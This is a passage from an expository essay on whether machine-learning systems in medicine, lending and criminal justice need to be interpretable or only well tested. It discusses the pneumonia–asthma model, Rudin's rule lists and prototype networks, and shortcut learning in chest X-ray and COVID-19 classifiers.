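Patients who differ from those in the trial are a harder problem. London acknowledges that doctors see many such patients and rely on judgements whose basis is often hidden even from their colleagues. He takes this as evidence that medicine already tolerates opacity. But a true explanation would help most with these patients, and all his cautionary examples involve false explanations.

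### The 2017 debate between LeCun and Caruana

In December 2017, LeCun defended testing in a debate at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The debate was part of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a symposium in Long Beach, California, that his opponent Rich Caruana, of Microsoft Research, helped organise. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists the event but has no recording. A viewer later linked to a video that he believed showed the debate, and reports of the arguments rest partly on the recollections of attendees and viewers.

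By these accounts, LeCun denied that machine learning had to be interpretable and preferred good predictions to good explanations. He held that testing is what matters in the end, and compared models to drugs. Researchers try a drug in stages, beginning with animals, and stop if too many people die.

Caruana replied that people can find some faults in a test only if they can read the model, and cited the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk. He had already warned in a talk that February, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), that black boxes could be dangerous in health care despite their high accuracy. LeCun reportedly conceded only that people have to be careful in testing.

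More tests on the same hospital records would not have exposed that fault, because the asthma patients in them had survived. A trial of the kind LeCun described would probably have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home and seen them get worse, whereas reading a model put nobody at risk.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a philosophical theory that would justify relying on opaque computations. They start with computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to check. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing any large simulation. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's theory to simulations, so that researchers are justified in believing the results of a reliable one. Goldman had compared a reliable process to a good espresso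 machine, where one good cup makes it more likely that the next will be good, rather than being a matter of luck as it would be with an unreliable machine.

Goldman didn't require anyone to show that a process was reliable. Durán and Formanek do require it, since otherwise the theory could not account for the effort scientists put into checking their methods. They describe four sources of evidence:

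- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real thing.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. One team compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic. One of them represented individual Italians and their contacts, and the other used population data for cells on a grid.
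- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Each source needs evidence of its own reliability, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends. They also have no measure of how much each source contributes. Two people could therefore accept the theory and still disagree about whether to trust a particular program.

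Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence under three headings: technical performance, connection to established science, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. Under the first, he cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its makers tested its software badly. He also warns that a system may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations agreed with local doctors' best judgement.

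Durán does not think a high test score is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they randomly shuffled the labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal based on his face. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any accepted body of knowledge about them.

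Someone who trusts tests could reply that this was just a bad test. Critics pointed out that the two sets of photographs came from different sources, and that the non-criminals more often seemed to be smiling. Testing on photographs taken the same way for both groups might have exposed the shortcut without any theory of crime. But people who knew something about crime had reason to distrust the score before anyone collected new pictures.

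Durán's second heading extends his theory beyond tests. That heading resembles Sullivan's demand for evidence connecting a model to the world, which is hard to meet without knowing which features the model uses. Durán presents his theory as an alternative to transparency, but he allows in a note that a defender of post-hoc explanations could look for justification there.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes adding complementarity to the list of evidence, meaning roughly that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. In the surgery example, the 940 cures would count in favour of trusting the person and the system together.

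### When an explanation is unnecessary

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it as a means to something else, such as justified beliefs or decisions that don't discriminate. People who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability have already settled on one solution and may overlook others. Someone worried about discrimination can examine the training data or compare outcomes between groups, as Norvig proposed. Someone who wants grounds for believing a diagnosis can look at how the system has performed in tests.

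Her argument works best when people can specify what they want well enough to check for it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) try to identify such cases. They hold that an explanation is unnecessary if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in real use, to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are systems that serve advertisements, sort post and prevent aircraft collisions. A badly chosen advertisement does little harm, but a collision is serious enough that trust in a system to prevent one has to rest on study and validation.

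Outside those conditions, they think the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is. A problem is incomplete if its designers have left out something that matters and have not quantified its effect. For example, a medical system may choose drugs for their effect on cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep taking them. It could do well on every test of cholesterol control and still recommend a drug that many patients stop taking within a month. The designers of a credit-scoring system may likewise be unable to list in advance everything that could make it discriminate.

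Krishnan's approach can deal with an omission once somebody has noticed it. The designers can measure how many patients stop taking the drug without explaining the model. An explanation could help them notice the omission, for instance by showing that the system gave no weight to side effects. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to test whether explanations help instead of assuming that they do, preferably with real users doing real tasks, and to compare them with the help that people get from a human's explanation.

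### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that many people demand too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a sentence by referring to the offence and the defendant's record, not to events in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should come with explanations at the same level, and that people should not generally insist on knowing how the algorithms work internally. Their conclusion is weaker than Hinton's because they still want the kind of reasons a judge gives.

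In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard: some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply this argument to automated transport, among other areas, where it seems plausible. If a driver hits a cyclist because he wasn't paying attention, a court can take away his licence, and other drivers are unaffected. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, thousands of other cars may be running the same software. Its makers have to find out which part went wrong, and an explanation as general as a judge's would not identify it.

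Human and machine decisions also differ in accountability. Peng noted that people have established ways to hold one another responsible for decisions but have not agreed on who is responsible for a machine's. It might be the company that sold the machine, the developers who wrote the code or the data scientists who built the model. An explanation could help decide between them, for instance by tracing a crash to a faulty sensor, but it would not settle who should pay if nobody had done anything wrong.

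Software can also be copied, so engineers can run it through millions of simulated journeys, including slight variations on the one that ended in the crash. Nobody can do that with a driver. London similarly thinks a computer system's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's. A stricter standard for machines could therefore mean more testing than is possible for people. But engineers can't work out what to repair from a crash rate alone.

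### The refused loan

A model's error rate may be irrelevant to someone who has been refused a loan. Suppose the model is right about 98 applicants in every 100 and equally accurate for every group. A woman it turns down may still be one of its errors, perhaps because the bank recorded her income as £3,000 instead of £30,000. She needs to know the reason for the refusal to find the mistake. If there was no mistake, she may want to know what to change before she applies again, or whether the bank took into account something she could reasonably object to. Doshi-Velez and Kim recognise this need when they distinguish understanding a model's general patterns from knowing why it rejected a particular application.

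The bank could meet part of her demand even though nobody can follow the model's calculations. It could show her the data it holds on her and rerun the model with one entry changed. If the output switches from "refuse" to "lend" when her debts are lowered by £2,000, she has learned something true about how the model treats her case. The rerun tests the model on a single case and also gives her an explanation.

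The bank's explanation may still be incomplete. The applicant might have got the loan with lower debts or with a different postcode, and the bank could choose to tell her only about the debts. Norvig's comparison of many decisions could reveal that applicants from her district are refused more often than others. But to find out whether her own address made the difference, she would need the bank to rerun her application with another postcode and tell her the result.

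## The case for models simple enough to read

A bank with a lending model simple enough to read could look at the model to see whether a postcode had counted against an applicant, instead of rerunning the application. Some researchers conclude that where people could lose their freedom or their lives because of a mistake, institutions should use such a model from the start rather than test a black box or try to explain it. Their standard example is the pneumonia study mentioned earlier, whose researchers refused to use their most accurate model.

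### Asthma in the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s several institutions jointly compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the study and one of its datasets, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. About 11 per cent of the patients had died.

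The researchers trained several kinds of model and compared them by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the network's lead was only about 0.02.

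Another method was less accurate than the network, but it produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about it. The doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the rule was probably true of the records. People with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and they probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster, so they died less often than other patients.

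The rule was still a dangerous guide to admission. A hospital deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what would happen to them at home, but the records showed only what happened under the treatment patients received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the held-out records include 100 asthma patients, of whom 5 died, and that 30 would have died if all had been sent home. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent will match the records, while one that gives their risk at home, 30 per cent, will look badly wrong.

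Caruana points out that an insurer could use the same rule safely, because insurers want to predict how many patients will die under the care they normally get. People therefore have to know both what a model has learned and what it is for before they can say whether it is right.

The researchers knew how to correct the asthma pattern in the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women had also survived because doctors treated them aggressively, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. The team decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it.

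A defender of tests could reply that researchers can check for this without reading the network, by changing the asthma entry in each record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. With 46 entries, they could check every one this way. But in a neural network the effect of one entry may depend on all the others, as the third pixel's did in the four-pixel example, so the result might differ from patient to patient.

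### One curve for each feature

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. This kind of model gives the patient a separate score for each feature and adds the scores up:

risk score = baseline + score for age + score for breathing rate + … + score for asthma

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))

The training algorithm learns each score as a curve. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to about 90 and then levels off. A doctor can look at the graph and judge whether it makes sense.

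Take a patient of 78 with asthma, a temperature of 38°C and 36 breaths a minute. All the scores here are invented:

| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age 78 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 36 breaths a minute | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Temperature 38°C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asthma | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Risk score | −2.1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
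| Probability of death | 11% | 18% | 25% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 15 per cent, it sends this patient home under the model as learned and admits him after either edit. The model subtracts 0.6 from the score of every patient with asthma, regardless of their other entries, so anyone who reads that one term can see how asthma affects the score in every case.

The +0.4 has to come from doctors' judgement, because the records don't show how asthma patients fare at home. The edit would probably lower the model's accuracy on held-out records, where asthma patients did well, so the usual test cannot confirm that the edited model is better. According to Caruana, deleting asthma from the data is not a good alternative. A model trained without it could instead use wheezing, which is also in the records, and the doctors would no longer have one obvious term to correct.

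Caruana and colleagues also allowed a few scores to depend on two features together. Their final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of these shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients. With the pairs included, the model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two methods that combine many decision trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The team did not train a new neural network, but Caruana says the model is as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

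The curves also showed patterns that the old rules had missed. Chest pain, heart disease and chronic lung disease all appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, so the researchers checked the data and found no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

But people can easily misread the curves. The risk of death jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, not causes. A readable model can still give little understanding of the disease, just as Fair's model gives little understanding of elections.

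A model can also be too large to read in full. The same researchers built one to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and data from almost 200,000 patients. It was about as accurate as the best competing method (0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could take in that many, so the researchers sorted them by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk. Sokol (2023) notes that calling a model too complicated to understand assumes an observer who makes that judgement. A doctor can follow the largest terms for one patient, but someone auditing the whole model may miss a dangerous term far down the list.

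### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) generalizes from cases like these and, like Peng, sees little reason to keep a black box that a readable model can imitate. If the imitation always matches, the black box is unnecessary. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the black box in the other 10 per cent, and its users may not know which cases those are.

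Even an imitation that gives nearly the same outputs as the original model may get the reasons wrong. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with. An imitation could therefore predict the model's outputs fairly well by using race, and the resulting explanation could be that a defendant is high risk because he is black, although the model never used race.

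Rudin's argument is weaker against a limited explanation, such as the bank's statement that an applicant would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt. That statement can be true of a black box without describing the rest of it. Rudin objects that the bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant, who might find a better-paid job sooner than pay off debt. This makes the explanation less useful to the applicant, but not false. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps is more serious. She shows a picture of a Siberian husky for which the map of evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the user can't learn from either map why the network chose the dog.

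Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and criticises DARPA's notional graph of the trade-off. This matters because a hospital might reasonably keep its black box if readable models were always much less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tables in which each entry has a plain meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

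Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years if a person meets any of three conditions:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

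The short list and COMPAS had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. The short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

CORELS finds such lists by looking for the one that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + (λ × number of rules)

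If λ is 0.01, a rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 34 per cent of cases and a list of ten misclassifies 30 per cent. Adding 0.01 for each rule gives totals of 0.37 and 0.40, so the algorithm chooses the shorter list. Trying every possible list would be impractical even for a fairly small dataset, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

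The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The example shows that a secret score may be no better than three public rules. The contest and the electricity grid are better evidence that complicated models are often unnecessary.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes. When data are limited, many different models are often about equally accurate. She calls these the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. This hypothesis is unproven, but it fits the finding that very different algorithms often score about the same on tabular data. It gives no reason for optimism where one kind of model clearly beats all the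 others.

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a similar result, a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already used. In *Open your black box classifier*, Lisboa (2023) claims that a readable model can represent any black box that estimates probabilities from tabular data, without loss of performance. That claim is much bolder than Rudin's, and a few successful examples could not establish it.

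Caruana shares her view of black boxes but disagrees with her about how much accuracy is lost by avoiding them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he says that the most accurate models usually are not very intelligible and that people often have to trade one quality for the other. His own results suggest how both of them can be partly right. Logistic regression lost accuracy on the pneumonia and readmission records, and researchers made up the difference only by developing a better kind of readable model.

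### Birds and prototypes

A rule list is no use for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group started instead from how people explain what they see. A birdwatcher may say that a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like that of a typical one. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, a neural network the group built to classify birds by comparisons of this kind.

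The first layers are those of an ordinary image network. They turn the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, each described by a list of numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is the description of a patch from an actual training photograph. For every prototype, the network finds the patch in the new photograph with the closest description and calculates

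similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives only 1.5. In one of the published examples, a bird's head scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species, and the species with the highest total wins.

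Training first pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the network identifies a species mostly by resemblance rather than by ruling out others.

Chen and colleagues added their prototypes to six standard networks and compared each with the original. On photographs cropped to the bird, two networks gained 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, and the other four lost between 0.3 and 3.5 points. Combining three of the networks with prototypes gave an accuracy of 84.8 per cent, about level with some of the best black boxes of the time. On uncropped photographs, a similar combination reached 80.8 per cent, while the best competitor listed reached 86.5. Combining networks also raises the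 number of prototypes from about 2,000 to 6,000, though a user only needs to see the few that mattered for her photograph.

### Grote's objections

The philosopher Thomas Grote favours readable models in medicine, but he thinks decision trees and regression models are unlikely to replace neural networks for tasks such as reading scans (*The Allure of Simplicity*, 2023), which weakens the case considerably. For those tasks, the realistic option is a hybrid like ProtoPNet, in which only part of the network is readable.

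Grote examines a readable network that Alina Barnett, Rudin and others built for mammograms. It compares the edge of a lump with prototypes learned partly from radiologists' markings, and estimates whether the lump is malignant. The network had an AUC of about 0.84, and the radiologists 0.91. Grote considers this close, though it means that in 100 pairs of one malignant and one harmless lump, the network would pick out the malignant lump in about 84 and the radiologists in 91. He also complains that it is unclear how an unrestricted neural network would have done, so nobody can say how much accuracy was lost by making this one readable.

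Grote also asks whether there is a clear line between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation, and whether it matters if a map of the important regions is built into the last layers or added afterwards. It matters in ProtoPNet because the network adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Changing them can change the species it picks, whereas removing a saliency map changes nothing. But the layers that describe the patches are as opaque as those of any other network. A user can see that two heads match without knowing whether the network matched their colour, shape or lighting. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) responded in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* with a method for explaining the prototypes after training, which added a post-hoc explanation to a model designed to do without one.

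In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report that the prototypes are also usually repetitive, so several prototypes for one species might all show its head. To fix this, they take descriptions of image patches from large, general-purpose vision models and group them into distinct parts. This may give users more varied parts to look at, but the descriptions still come from an opaque network.

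Grote prefers readable models mainly because they may perform more reliably in new hospitals. The models that top a benchmark often fit its peculiarities, and he would rather have a system whose workings doctors know reasonably well than one that "perform[s] miraculously well under certain conditions" and can fail badly in others. He admits that this is partly a value judgement. The pneumonia study gives his argument only limited support, because the readable models learned the same misleading pattern about asthma that the researchers attributed to the network. They became safer only once someone read them and knew enough medicine to object to the pattern. Grote also cites research in which people struggled to spot mistakes even in quite simple readable models, because there was too much information to take in.

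### Where readable models can compete

The case for readable models is strongest for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data, such as admitting patients, granting bail or lending money. An institution can train a black box to see how much accuracy is possible, then look for a readable model that comes close. Rudin concedes that this may take a lot of computing and expert time, but argues that the expense is small compared with the cost of a flawed model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) treats low-stakes uses such as online advertising differently, because a single mistake does little harm.

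Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. That report would be useful even where the black box is more accurate, because a hospital could see how many extra correct diagnoses it gained by using a model it can't read.

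For images and speech, Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance. Hybrid models, in which people can read how the network combines the evidence but not how it recognises each piece, have come close to black boxes on some image tasks. Grote describes one called BagNets, which adds up the evidence from small patches of a picture and did nearly as well as the leading networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

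Researchers have also adapted prototypes to sequences of data. But a prototype network adds up evidence for each answer on a fixed list, and a program that summarizes a patient's notes has no such list. No model simple enough to read can write these summaries as well as a large language model. Rudin's rule would therefore let a hospital use the black box, and its doctors would need some other reason to believe the summaries.

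## Failures that test scores do not show

If nobody can read the program that summarises a patient's notes, good test results are the obvious reason to trust it. People who prefer tests and people who prefer explanations agree that nobody should rely on a system that fails its tests, but they disagree about systems that pass, because a score can be accurate for the cases tested even when the system has faults that appear only in use.

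### A network that reads only the hospital's mark

Suppose the technicians at a hospital put a small mark on scans from the ward with the sickest patients. Of 1,000 scans from this hospital, 500 are from people with a disease and 500 are from people without it. The mark appears on 475 of the ill patients' scans and 25 of the healthy ones. A network that uses only the mark, and labels a scan "ill" whenever it has one, will be right 95 per cent of the time. It will do about as well on scans randomly held out for testing, because the mark will be just as informative there.

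A new hospital buys the network. Half of its patients are also ill, but its technicians put the same mark on every scan from one of their two machines, regardless of the patient.

| | Ill, marked | Ill, unmarked | Healthy, marked | Healthy, unmarked | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 950 (95%) |
| New hospital | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 (50%) |

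The network now does no better than a coin flip. In a clinic that never uses the mark, it would classify every patient as healthy. If only 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients were ill, its accuracy would again be 95 per cent, even though it would miss all 50.

Training and testing at the original hospital both favour this network. A rival that based its predictions on the tissue and was right 90 per cent of the time at every hospital would be far more useful, but researchers who saw only the held-out scores from the original hospital would reject it.

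### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the scans were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

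Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia in scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out scans from both sources combined, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana, 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. AUC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. The combined score can exceed both separate scores because, in most such pairs in the combined set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the scans, gave an AUC of 0.861.

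When the researchers trained a network only to identify which hospital a scan came from, it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to show left and right, and the token's style helped the network identify the hospital. Covering the token would not have prevented this, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

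Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Each training collection had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5 per cent of the total had pneumonia. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new scans from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia raised the test score without making the network any better at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

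It is less certain whether the network had become worse at finding pneumonia, because Indiana had only 39 positive scans. The 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from their own hospital, though they did worse at the other training hospital.

A hospital that trains and tests a network only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients' portable X-rays from emergency department ones without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

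### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had few scans of infected patients. They often took these from one source and scans of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied this approach to find out what neural networks learn from such data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They combined 408 COVID-19 scans, mostly from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 scans from the NIH that predated the disease.

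The networks did well on held-out scans from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish scans, expecting fewer shortcuts because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out scans and badly on the other collection. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it.

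To check one suspected shortcut, researchers swapped the left-right markers between an infected patient's scan and an uninfected patient's, leaving the appearance of the lungs unchanged. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. These figures come from one pair of scans.

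Testing a network at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex in scans from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital without detecting the disease. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is partly an inference. They showed that features such as sex were available to the networks and carried over to new hospitals, but did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on each feature.

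The failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used these models rarely or never, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But shortcuts wasted a lot of work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites them as a major reason that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

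### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the training data rewarded the shortcut. Data can also leave open which of several rules a network should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of

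β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.25 a day. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 fits, because 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. So does one with β = 0.3 and D = 20, because 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. No test on further data from the same weeks would separate them. But in a population with no immunity, the model predicts that about 15 per cent of people will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 53 per cent at the peak of the second.

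The training data may not determine the values of a neural network's millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify photographs, using the same data and procedure but varying random choices such as the starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test, and their scores typically differed from that average by about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the typical difference grew to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated photographs. Larger networks, first trained on 300 million images, were more accurate on every test, but their scores also varied much more on some of the altered photographs than on the ordinary test.

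The same thing happened when researchers trained ten versions of a medical system meant for real use, a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the final stage. The versions' scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two versions gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. Ten networks and 287 pictures from that camera are enough to show that such differences exist, but too few to estimate well how large they usually are.

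Models that people can read can also have failures that test scores do not show. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure in the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. All the models did about equally well on British people, but how well a model did on them was only weakly correlated (0.135) with how well it did on people of other backgrounds. Reading which variants each model used would not show which of them affect the eye.

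Rudin hopes that among many equally accurate models there will be one that people can understand. D'Amour and colleagues point out that some of the others will fail on images from a new camera. Their result also means that if a hospital retrains its network with the same program and data, it cannot assume that the old network's test results on unusual cases apply to the new one.

Adversarial images, such as the panda that a network classified as a gibbon, are a more extreme case of a fault that ordinary test scores don't show. To make one, an attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's error, then changes the pixels slightly to raise it. Random test pictures almost never contain such a pattern, so a network can have an excellent score and still be easy to fool. In a mathematical analysis of a simple network, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift designed against one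 network could triple its error but barely affect another with the same test score. In practice, however, pictures designed to fool one network often fool others. This weakness matters a great deal if somebody has a reason to attack the system, and much less for a hospital whose scans come only from its own machines.

### Whether newer models still take shortcuts

The networks in these studies are small by present standards, so larger and more varied training data might have solved the problem. Researchers who study tissue samples now start from foundation models, which are large networks that have been trained on many microscope slides and can be adapted to particular diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of them. The medical centre that had prepared a slide was easier to predict from a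 model's internal description of the slide than the type of cancer was. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy for all but one of the models.

A model can contain information about the centre without relying on it, so the pattern of its mistakes is better evidence of reliance. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, De Jong and colleagues traced the errors to slides of other cancers from the same centre. A later comparison by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes, found that none of 20 models was fully robust to differences between centres. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but correcting for each centre's staining and other peculiarities did not remove the drop in performance between centres. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a foundation model can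 pass into many of the tools built on it.

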